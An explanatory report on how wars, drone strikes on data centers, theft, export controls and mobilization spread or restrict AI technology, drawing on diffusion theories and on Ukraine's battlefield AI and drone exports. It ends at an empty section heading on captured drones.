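# How armed and cyber conflict spreads or restricts AI technology

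## What does it mean for conflict to spread or restrict AI?

Wars, sabotage and hacking affect which states, companies and armed groups have AI, how soon they get it and what they can do with it. Conflict can spread AI by bringing technology used in one war to other militaries. In May 2026 the US War Department awarded a contract worth up to $500 million for AI-guided drones, including an interceptor that Ukraine had already used against Russian drones. Conflict can also restrict AI by damaging the computers it runs on. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit five data centers in Russia and disrupted banking, online shopping and AI chatbots, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). Companies lost computing they already had.

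Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users by any route, and it includes their learning to use it well. Proliferation is the diffusion of a dangerous capability to actors whom others want to keep from having it. The term came to AI from nuclear weapons and implies a judgment about who should not have the technology. The United States regards Iran's transfer of armed drones to the Houthi movement in Yemen as proliferation, while the Houthis regard it as military aid. One decision often causes both diffusion and proliferation. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, welcome and unwelcome users get it on the same day. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore puts diffusion, proliferation and release method under one heading. The usual worry about proliferation is misuse by terrorists or hostile states. *AI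 Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the less obvious worry that AI able to help with AI research lets more actors do the most advanced work, which makes any agreed pause harder to arrange.

A kinetic attack uses physical force, for example from a drone, missile or bomb. A cyberattack works through software and networks to steal or alter data or to stop machines from running. This difference matters for the spread of AI because a hacker can copy a file and leave the original in place, while a missile can only damage or destroy its target.

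### Having AI, using it well, and advancing it

A claim that a war spread AI, or set it back, can refer to three different outcomes. One is possession, meaning who has the technology at all. With nuclear weapons, possession is most of what matters, because a society either has them or doesn't. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) contrasts this with AI, describing risky capabilities as spreading gradually from the major laboratories to far more states, firms and individuals.

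Effective use is a separate outcome from possession, and it can come years later. Brett Velikovich, who heads the American drone maker Powerus, estimates that about 99 percent of success in a strike with an FPV drone (a small drone that a pilot steers through its camera) depends on the operator. His estimate appears in InternetUA's *Українська технологія для запуску роїв дронів зацікавила Пентагон* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Forbes article. Velikovich is promoting software that lets one operator direct a group of drones, so the estimate is also part of a sales pitch. Still, an army with ten thousand drones and two hundred trained pilots is less capable than its number of drones suggests.

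Conflict can also affect how fast frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, improve. That pace can stay the same even when a whole country loses its computers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) points out that Russia was never a rival to the United States or China in AI. The loss of Russian supercomputers therefore probably does not delay frontier models at all.

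Military AI and frontier AI also overlap less than their shared name suggests. Russia's Lancet drone circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. In the last stretch of its flight, it recognizes targets with a Jetson module, a computer small enough to fit on the drone, made by the American chip company Nvidia, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). A country can get very good at this kind of AI without being close to building a frontier model. Conversely, the United States leads Russia in frontier AI by a wide margin but makes only about 50,000 drones a year, far fewer than Russia or Ukraine.

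### The parts of AI and how exposed each one is

"AI" in these arguments covers chips, buildings, files, people and weapons, and an adversary can do different things to each.

| Part | Destroy it | Copy it | Capture it | Withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Yes, with blast, fire or smoke | Hardly: a stolen design still needs an advanced factory | Yes: they are small and work elsewhere | Yes, by refusing to sell |
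| Data centers | Yes, easily | Only by building another | Only by taking the land under them | Yes, by refusing to rent out computing |
| Power | Yes: plants, lines and transformers | No | Only with territory | Yes, by cutting supply or rationing it |
| Model weights | Only by finding every copy | Yes, perfectly, and the owner keeps the original | Yes, on seized machines | Yes, until someone leaks, steals or releases them |
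| Methods | Hardly, once several people know them | Yes, from papers, leaks or former staff | Only through documents and people | For a while, until others rediscover them |
| Data | Yes, where no backup exists | Yes | Yes | Yes, by controlling access |
| Skilled people | Yes: war kills and scatters them | Slowly, by training others | Yes, by hiring or detaining them | Partly, with travel and employment rules |
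| Finished weapons | Yes | Slowly, by taking one apart | Yes, on the battlefield | Yes, with export bans |

Conflict can spread AI through the theft of model weights and restrict it through damage to data centers. Weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and whoever holds the file can run the model. A thief who copies it deprives the owner only of exclusivity. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights become available, with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. A data center can be taken only by capturing the ground it stands on. But according to Fortune, it is a softer target than an oil refinery because a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to the servers or to the equipment that powers and cools them.

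A group that steals the weights of a large frontier model cannot use them without servers to run it. Governments that want to hold AI back therefore concentrate on compute, the chips and machines on which AI models are trained and run. They can count chips, trace them and refuse to ship them, which they cannot do with an idea. Chips are also fragile. Specialists in Meduza's article feared that soot, drawn in by cooling systems that use outside air, had settled on server boards the flames never reached, where it can cause short circuits. Replacing the damaged Nvidia chips could take Russia years.

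Data and workloads can survive the loss of a data center if the owner planned for it. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian technology company Yandex moved its workloads to other sites after the first October strike, although the company warned customers that they might not be able to create new cloud resources. Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, which has limited its losses from Russian attacks. But after Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, the company said in September 2026 that it could not restore customers' access to the data and resources at two of them. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) argues that policymakers should consider protecting the buildings themselves.

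War produces some data that is valuable for training AI. Software that recognizes tanks under camouflage nets has to learn from many real images of them, and Ukraine has more of these than almost anyone. Foreign armies and companies had been asking for the images. In March 2026, the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use the data to train their drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). Russia and its partners get no such access, so the data can spread AI to some armies while Ukraine withholds it from others.

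Ukraine has treated its finished weapons more cautiously. It struggled for years to arm its own million soldiers and was wary of letting its manufacturers sell abroad (Livingstone, 2026, *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs*). The war made these weapons desirable but also kept them from being exported. That has begun to change. In July 2026, the United States and Ukraine signed a statement of intent that opens the way for Ukrainian combat drones to go to the United States for testing, according to Raufoglu's *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*.

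Skill is the hardest thing for a government at war to restrict, because people take it with them when they leave. Kempkey and colleagues argue that war zones spread tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't download, such as how to keep a drone flying while the enemy jams its signal. They judge that terrorists and criminal groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI.

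### The channels through which conflict acts

Put these parts together with what states do in wartime, and eight main channels come out.

Demonstration does not require a transfer. Other armies see what works in combat and buy or imitate it. Militarnyi's *Pentagon to Buy $500 Million Worth of AI Drones Tested in Ukraine* reports that the Merops interceptor in the American contract has helped destroy more than 4,000 Russian drones. The figure comes from Twentyfour Industries, the German company due to manufacture the interceptor. The company has an interest in the number, which is the kind of evidence a demonstration supplies. In Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, Ukraine's defense AI chief says of the country, "This is the place where you can understand whether your system works."

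Capture and transfer move the technology itself, as when soldiers recover a drone from a field and take it apart, or when one ally gives another weapons, data and training. Theft by spies or hackers works best for model weights, methods and data, because these are easy to copy.

Destruction removes chips, buildings and power. It can also restrict AI indirectly, since a data center whose local grid is down stops running once its backup fuel runs out. The threat of destruction alone can deter investment, because a company that fears drones may build elsewhere or not at all. Evidence of this deterrence can be weaker than it sounds. In *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* (Kitson, 2026), Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser who founded a think tank on data centers, calls them high-priority military targets, and in Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026)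 he urges Europe to slow down its "AI factories". A canceled building would be evidence of deterrence, but Paryavi is only advising investors and governments.

Trade limits include sanctions and export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods, software or know-how abroad. Secrecy restricts AI when a laboratory or ministry publishes less or admits fewer users because it fears how an enemy would use the material.

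In mobilization, a government directs money, companies and infrastructure toward a war effort or toward readiness for one. The Insider describes Ukraine as the largest testing ground for the military AI of Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose clients include the CIA and the Pentagon. Mobilization also extends to the power supply. In April 2026, President Trump issued two determinations on grid equipment and large energy projects under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry toward national defense. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) discusses these determinations as part of the effort to power American data centers.

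Several of these channels can either spread or restrict AI. A country that cannot buy chips has a stronger reason to make its own. Investment that avoids one region may go to another. An attack that destroys computing also shows others a cheap way to do the same. Iran's drones exposed the weakness of data centers in the Gulf months before Russia and Ukraine were hitting each other's, though whether either side got the idea from Iran is a guess.

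### The missing comparison

Examples of each channel are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the conflict caused the change, because AI also spreads without conflict. Companies sell it, researchers publish their methods, and some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Better chips and algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reproduce a given capability. As this requirement falls, more actors can build models, including dangerous ones, that only a few could build before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect.

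The effect of a war is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the war, which nobody can observe. Often the difference is in timing. If an army fields autonomous interceptors in 2026 that it would otherwise have fielded in 2029, the war brought them forward by three years, which is a smaller effect than giving the army interceptors it would never have had.

A claim that destruction set a country back "by years" means little unless it specifies whether the comparison is with the country's own earlier level, the level it would have reached in peace, or the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for some capability halves every year, and that bombs destroy half the chips of a country that had just enough for it. A year later, the remaining chips are enough, and the country has regained the capability without buying anything. But it still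 trails every rival that lost nothing.

Mexico's drug cartels are a good example of how the comparison gets left out. Their drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023 alone, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. In 2025, reports appeared that cartel-linked operatives had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly drones, but Kempkey and colleagues note that the growth in attacks predates these reports. The twentyfold jump in 2021 also came before Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, so training in that phase of the war cannot have caused it. Such training may have made later attacks more skillful, but we can't tell from a count of attacks.

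The same paper nonetheless says that wars of this kind almost certainly speed the development and spread of military AI. It cites the exchange of battlefield lessons among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the spread of battle-tested systems, and rising spending on autonomous weapons. The spending is the weakest evidence, and the paper acknowledges that much of it may have little to do with any particular conflict.

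The claim is easier to support for individual systems, because their origins can be traced. *Chairman Wicker Commends Pentagon for Accelerating Counter Drone Production with New Contract* (2026), from Senator Wicker's office, credits Perennial Autonomy, the American maker of the Merops interceptor, with developing its products together with Ukraine. The Merops would probably not exist in its present form without the war. The case is less clear for the Ukrainian company Swarmer's software, which Powerus is promoting. Velikovich says the software's combat record matters a great deal for convincing American officials. But 48 companies are taking part in the Pentagon's competition for cheap attack drones, and the Pentagon would presumably have found swarm software without the war. The war may have affected whose software it buys, and how soon, more than whether it gets any.

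## What does research on earlier military technologies predict for AI?

Theories of how military technology usually spreads can help us estimate roughly when an army would have acquired a technology without a war. Political scientists developed these theories mostly by studying battleships, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, and have since tested some of them on armed drones. The theories' predictions for AI differ, largely because political scientists disagree about whether the hard part is wanting a technology, paying for it, building it or reorganizing to use it.

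### Copying the strongest rival

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that because no world government protects states from each other, a state that fights with outdated methods risks defeat. Rival states therefore copy the military innovations of the most capable state, and their armed forces come to resemble each other. In this theory, states learn from war which innovations are worth copying.

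Prussia fits the theory well. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz writes that every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project power quickly. Other armies then reorganized to do the same.

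For AI, Waltz's theory predicts that the great powers will quickly copy any system that proves itself in war. A rival that could copy a proven innovation but chose not to would be evidence against the theory, and aircraft carriers provide a good deal of it. Most countries preferred to buy submarines and anti-ship missiles that could sink carriers rather than carriers themselves, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of an earlier book by Horowitz. A defender of Waltz can answer that this is also a response to competition, but then the theory predicts only that states will respond somehow, not which of them will have AI.

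### Cost and organizational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory, which explains the spread of military innovations by their financial cost and by how much a military must change its doctrine, training and recruitment to adopt them. The financial cost is chiefly the price of each unit, which tends to be lower when the technology also has a civilian market. Innovations that require more money or more organizational change spread more slowly, and fewer states try to adopt them. An attempt succeeds if the state has the money and the capacity for change that the innovation requires.

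A military's capacity for change is hard to measure. Horowitz estimates it from three things, according to Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. He expects a military to adapt more easily if it defines its job broadly, which he judges from internal documents, if it spends more on experiments, and if it is younger. He counts age from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost, so by this measure losing a major war makes a military better able to adopt something new, but winning one does not.

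War also enters the theory through what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, the first time other states can see roughly what an innovation can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, develop a counter to it, ally with or against its owner, or stay neutral. The demonstration starts the process, but cost and organization largely determine how it goes. Horowitz chose four cases that differ on both:

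| Innovation | Cost | Organizational change | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies tried to counter it or gave up competing |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Few states built them; many relied on American protection |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium | New naval powers such as Germany gained on Britain |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

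Costly military innovations favor states that are already powerful, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require a lot of organizational change give the first adopter a longer lead. The Soviet Union, for example, tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. The first adopter is not always the inventor. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy, the world's best with battleships, saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and used the carrier as a mobile airfield.

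The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies complains that Horowitz defines organizational capacity so loosely that the theory risks explaining any result after the fact, since any state that succeeded can be said to have had the capacity. The theory also does little to explain which states want a weapon. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, and South Korea dropped its own program once it had American nuclear protection. A fair test would rate militaries' organizational capacity before an innovation appears. The theory would be wrong if old, narrowly focused militaries then adopted a disruptive system as quickly and as well as flexible ones with the same budgets.

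### Why stolen plans may not be enough

A state that can afford a weapon may still be unable to make it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to imitate than they were a century ago. They compare Imperial Germany, which matched Britain's new battleships before the First World War, with China, which struggled to match American stealth fighters even with the help of cyber espionage. Germany could adapt skills that its shipyards and steelworks already had. An F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts, by Horowitz's count, and a small flaw in one can cause a failure elsewhere. Preventing such failures takes tacit knowledge from work on earlier aircraft, and stolen plans don't contain that knowledge.

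The Gillis' argument fits some parts of AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, write that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, have stayed ahead for decades. They attribute these leads to industrial capacity, huge investment and manufacturing experience. Model weights are different because they are the finished model, so someone who obtains them does not have to build it. The argument therefore applies much better to chipmakers than to AI laboratories.

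The methods for training models are somewhere in between. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's release revealed the most useful information, which was that the approach worked at scale. In Horowitz's terms, the release was a demonstration point that didn't require a war. If commercial products can serve as demonstration points, wars matter less for the spread of AI than they did for the spread of aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons.

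DeepSeek's R1 is evidence against extending the Gillis' argument to AI methods, although DeepSeek already had skilled engineers. To refute their original argument, a country would have to use stolen plans to field a complex weapon as good as the original without first developing the industry needed to make it.

### Who acquired armed drones

Armed drones offer a more recent test. Only three countries had them before 2011, according to DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020). In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann reported almost a dozen by 2016. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive*, by Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, puts the number at eighteen, using data that run to 2019. Military drones of any kind, armed or not, were more common. Pickrell (2019) reported that Bard College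 researchers counted about 60 countries with them in 2010 and 95 in 2019.

The United States has used armed drones to kill people since 2001, and other governments knew this. Very few of them acquired armed drones over the following decade, which counts against Waltz's theory.

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) compiled the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and used it to test whether interests or capacities explained which states got them. Countries that faced territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, but technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programs than regimes that mix features of the two.

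*Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) revised earlier findings with data on the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. It found that regime type had no significant effect until 2010, but from 2011 on, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. Status-seeking states were also more likely to pursue them.

The researchers attribute the change to China's entry into the export market. The United States had limited its sales under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement that restricts exports of systems able to carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometers, but China is not a formal member. Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* says that few of China's 11 customers were democracies, and that American restraint had unintentionally shaped which kinds of countries could get armed drones.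 CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank that tracked drone transfers from 1995 to 2023, also attributes a sharp increase in the spread of military drones to Iran and Turkey.

Conflict mattered mainly because it made countries want drones. Whether they got them depended heavily on having a technology industry or a willing seller. The statistics also don't isolate the effect of combat. A country can have a territorial dispute for fifty years without fighting over it, and a country that learns from someone else's war may face no threat. War also affects who can sell drones. Iran began building them during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, and a statistical model that treats supply as separate from conflict will miss this.

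In their 2016 article, Horowitz and colleagues also forecast that drones would not be decisive in wars between states, because air defenses could shoot them down. This was reasonable for large, slow and expensive aircraft, but a forecast based on the cost of a technology can fail when the cost falls. The 2016 forecast fits the cheap drones of the Ukraine war much less well, since an army can afford to lose most of them.

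### Why commercial AI should spread faster than stealth aircraft

In his 2018 article, Horowitz applies his theory to narrow AI, meaning systems for a limited task such as recognizing images. He compares stealth technology with railroads. Few countries can copy stealth because it has only military uses, costs a lot per aircraft and is very complex. Railroads also had great military value, but companies wanted them for shipping goods and built dense networks in many countries, so no army could keep an advantage in railroads for long.

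Horowitz expects AI to spread more as railroads did. AI has commercial uses in shopping, agriculture and stock trading, so companies sell it abroad and foreign competitors copy it. Some developers publish their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Running a trained algorithm takes much less computing power than training it. If military AI draws on this commercial technology, it should spread fast and give its inventor only a short lead.

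He identifies two developments that would reverse the prediction. First, the computing needed to create advanced AI could become too expensive for companies in most countries. AI would then spread only through deliberate channels such as trade, hacking and agreements between governments. Second, the most important military uses could have no civilian equivalent. A retailer has no use for software that coordinates a battle, and military systems require protection from hacking and deception that most civilian systems do not need.

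The first of these has partly come true. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but finished models have kept spreading, partly because developers publish weights and partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Horowitz allowed for this when he wrote that algorithms spread more easily once they exist as software. The second is still unresolved. His optimistic case would fail if commercial AI were available everywhere and only two or three countries still had useful military AI a decade later.

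A technology can spread quickly without bringing benefits quickly. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that find uses across the whole economy. In the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he says that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that put the newest inventions to use throughout their economies, not necessarily the ones that monopolized them. This depended on having many people with ordinary engineering skills. For AI, Ding recommends teaching such skills in places like community colleges. He thinks the United States is better placed than China, where many companies still don't use cloud computing.

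If Ding is right, losing a few data centers should hurt a country less in the long run than a war that drives its engineers abroad. It would count against his theory if a country monopolized the best models and pulled ahead economically for a generation while a rival that used AI more widely fell behind. Nobody can test this soon, because Ding expects the effects of a general-purpose technology to take decades. His theory also concerns national wealth, and an army may gain from AI long before the economy does.

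### The dispute over the term "arms race"

The defense analyst Paul Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that what politicians often call an AI arms race is not one, first because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. He then applies a definition from the scholar Michael Wallace, in which an arms race occurs when two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25.

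Scharre accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable rivals, but says they fail Wallace's test on spending growth. One estimate put American defense research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. That figure doesn't measure growth, but even if the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a year and cut nothing else, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent. The estimate is now six years old, so Scharre's conclusion may be out of date.

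Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own security make others less secure. He still thinks it is dangerous, because each side may automate more decisions just to keep up with the other's speed. He would call that an arms race in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey. Hurry also leads developers to skip tests. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people.

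One reply is that military budgets are the wrong measure, because most AI funding is private and what it produces can have military uses. Scharre answers that most private AI spending doesn't go into weapons, so counting it makes the word "arms" even less suitable. There is no agreed alternative measure. According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, so many statistics are available that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants." Kempkey and colleagues think arms-race dynamics are already observable, but they don't apply Wallace's threshold.

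Another reply is that officials believe there is a race and act on that belief. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary: "Military AI is going to be a race." They disagree with him, though for different reasons than Scharre. They argue that a race needs a finish line, which AI lacks, and that the leader's discoveries leak to its competitors, so faster progress by the leader can speed up the others too. But they fear that treating AI as a race could create one, as each government sees the other's investment as a threat.

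AI that improves itself might make the AI race winnable, since a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. This is the least certain part of their argument because it depends on how much AI can speed up AI research, which is still changing.

Whether we call AI competition an arms race affects what we should expect a war to do. In an arms race, a war that demonstrates one side's AI should make its rivals spend more. If AI development is mainly commercial, the same war mostly redirects engineers and money that would have gone into AI anyway. Scharre's view would no longer hold if competition over AI made American and Chinese military budgets both grow by more than 10 percent a year.

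### Four AI systems on Horowitz's two variables

Horowitz's theory predicts different outcomes for different kinds of AI. The scores and speeds below are rough estimates based on his two variables, not his own figures.

| System | Cost | Organizational change | Who should get it | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap drone with on-board target recognition | Low | Low for a few drones, high for thousands | Almost any army and many armed groups | A few years, but longer for use on a large scale |
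| Targeting software for a headquarters | Medium | High | Rich militaries and their close allies | A few years to buy, perhaps a decade to use well |
| AI hacking agent | Low, once someone has trained the model | Low for people who already hack | Spy agencies and criminals | Months after a capable model becomes available |
| Training of a frontier model | Very high | Medium, and mostly inside companies | A few companies in the richest states | Years, with latecomers still behind |

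The drone is cheap because its parts are also sold for civilian use. *The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, makes this point about drones in general and adds that the training needed for combat slows their adoption. Target recognition software should reduce this delay by doing some of the pilot's work. An army that wants to use thousands of drones still needs repair shops, defenses against jamming, and commanders willing to spend less on tanks. The theory therefore predicts that ownership of such drones will spread quickly, but that skill in using them will spread much less evenly. The theory will clearly have failed if only rich states have these drones ten years from now.

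Targeting software costs less to copy than a fighter aircraft, but adopting it can disrupt an army's organization. Horowitz points out that Project Maven, an American program that began by using AI to analyze drone footage, was relatively easy to adopt because it didn't threaten any high-status job. Software that helps run a battle is harder to adopt because it requires new specialists and changes in who gets promoted, and senior officers may resist both. War probably has its largest effect on this resistance, because the danger of defeat can overcome objections that would last for years in peacetime.

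The largest expense in building a hacking agent is training the underlying model, which a commercial developer may already have paid for. A professional hacking group hardly has to reorganize to use one. Based on Horowitz's variables, hacking agents should spread fastest of the four and worry the established powers most. But the developer can refuse to release the model or can limit who uses it, an obstacle the theory leaves out. The history of armed drones suggests that such a refusal works until another supplier appears.

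Frontier training, like a nuclear program, costs too much for most states, so they ally with an owner or buy access. But a state can build a nuclear bomb slowly, and even a crude one is a powerful weapon. A state that needs ten years to match today's best AI model will have a model that is ten years out of date. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to the battleship. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, it made older battleships obsolete, including its own. Germany gained because it had less of an old fleet to replace. A new training method that made existing data centers much less useful could help a latecomer to AI in the same way.

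## Does combat spread military AI to other states and armed groups?

Horowitz's theory predicts that cheap drones with on-board target recognition will spread faster than most other military AI. The war in Ukraine is a good test of this because both armies use such drones and Ukraine has begun sharing its technology with allies. So far the war has spread drones, battlefield data and flying skills to other countries. AI systems, or the means to train them, have reached a few allied states, mostly in 2026. Kempkey and colleagues have not yet seen AI reach armed groups from a war zone.

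Military AI that spreads through combat usually starts as a response to an urgent need at the front. Soldiers try out a system, engineers correct it, and its combat record attracts foreign buyers. The technology can then leave the country through sales, capture, people who know how to use it, or data for training other systems.

### How Ukraine develops AI during the war

Russia attacks Ukraine with large numbers of Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that explode on impact, and a human pilot steering an interceptor can chase only one at a time. In *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said these mass attacks are why interceptors need to detect, identify and destroy targets on their own. The Dataroom, built on Palantir's software, is a secure collection of ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets that Ukrainian companies use to train and test their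 models. More than 100 companies were using it by June 2026, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, in which the ministry repeated its aim of putting computer vision on every drone at the front.

Jamming creates a similar need in drones that attack ground targets. An ordinary FPV drone is useless once its pilot loses the video signal, which often happens in the last few hundred meters. The ministry describes two common remedies in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. In one, the pilot picks a target and the drone steers itself through the final stage of the flight. In the other, the drone flies to an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic," a phrase that doesn't specify whether a person approves the strike.

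Ukrainian units have also used software that lets one operator mark a target while several drones coordinate the attack among themselves. Kempkey and colleagues, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report from September 2025, call this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. A researcher at RUSI, a British defense institute, thought it was not a full swarm, which many would define as hundreds of drones moving together autonomously.

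Engineers learn quickly which of these ideas fail. Troops upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the software that gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield. Specialists at Brave1, a government program for defense technology, check the results. Units earn points for verified hits and spend them on new equipment in Brave1's online shop, which has delivered more than 774,000 items, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). Manufacturers can see almost in real time how their products perform. The UK government said in 2025 that drone technology was changing every six weeks on average.

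Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. AI may have contributed to the rise, but so may a larger supply of drones. The ministry also counts any impact on the intended target as a hit, even if it destroyed nothing. Hits per drone launched would better measure the software's contribution. The points system is also biased toward weapons whose effects show up on video.

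The footage also feeds Avengers, a system that searches drone video for vehicles, guns and soldiers. In September 2024, a deputy defense minister said it was finding about 12,000 Russian targets a week. According to the ministry's figures from August 2026, Avengers processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, but these figures can't be converted into a weekly count. The ministry doesn't say how often the software mistakes something else for a target. A system that finds most tanks but raises ten false alarms for each one could take up more of analysts' time than it saves.

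Russia has similar technology. Its Lancet drone recognizes targets with a commercial Nvidia module sold for robots and cameras, and Russia gets such parts despite sanctions. In October 2026, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported that Russia was using AI to recognize targets and plan drones' routes. The war may have spread this kind of AI without either army copying the other, because both face jamming and both can combine small commercial computers with published vision software.

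### Combat records and foreign sales

In May 2026, the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, praised DELTA to the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони* (2026). A contract is better evidence than praise. When Britain and Palantir agreed in September 2025 to develop AI for military planning and targeting, the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* advertised the tools as "already tested in Ukraine." Palantir was already well known and had the Pentagon and the CIA as clients, but the test in Ukraine probably made the deal easier to defend.

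The Merops interceptor, which the Pentagon is buying for up to $500 million, has a closer link to the war. Its maker is Perennial Autonomy, the company of former Google head Eric Schmidt, and The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes the company as a key player in the use of AI on the Ukrainian front. An American company therefore improved its product in the war with Ukrainian help and sold it to its own government. Ukraine contributed the targets, the soldiers' complaints and the combat record. It now offers weapons developers combat trials through its Test in Ukraine program, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes as part of the country's defense-technology system.

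Ukrainian companies have found it much harder to sell abroad. According to Lawfare, the commission that authorizes arms exports either didn't meet or rejected every application, although Ukraine never banned exports by law. This began to change in the summer of 2025, after months of lobbying. In February 2026 the commission approved most of 40 applications. Kohanets, in *Ukraine Could Export Billions in Military Goods in 2026*, relayed a Reuters report that exports could reach several billion dollars that year. By 2 July, Ukraine had signed six "Drone Deals," ten-year agreements that provide for defense technology exports, and more than 20 other countries were preparing to join, according to УНН's *Україна підписала шість угод у межах Drone Deal* (2026). In *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*, the defense ministry promised these partners export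 permits within 30 days.

Actual sales are far smaller. In LB.ua's *Five flaws in Ukraine's arms export decree* (2026), Ihor Fedirko, head of an arms makers' association, counted no more than ten small export contracts in nearly a year. His members want looser rules, which gives him a reason to stress the failures. But LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026), an interview with the commission's new chairman, reports that a fast track for low-risk goods had produced no permits in its first three months. The commission had also stopped work for over a month in the summer because its leadership changed. Lawfare puts the industry's capacity in 2026 at $50 billion, so these contracts can have used very little of it.

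The war with Iran increased foreign demand for Ukrainian arms. Adamowski (2026), in *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up*, expected Gulf states under threat from Iran to be among the first to buy Ukrainian air defense on a large scale. According to *Exports under special supervision* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, this interest strengthened Kyiv's belief that it could use arms exports politically, by choosing partners based on their support against Russia. If it does, who buys Ukrainian technology will depend as much on political support for Ukraine as on demand.

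### Captured drones

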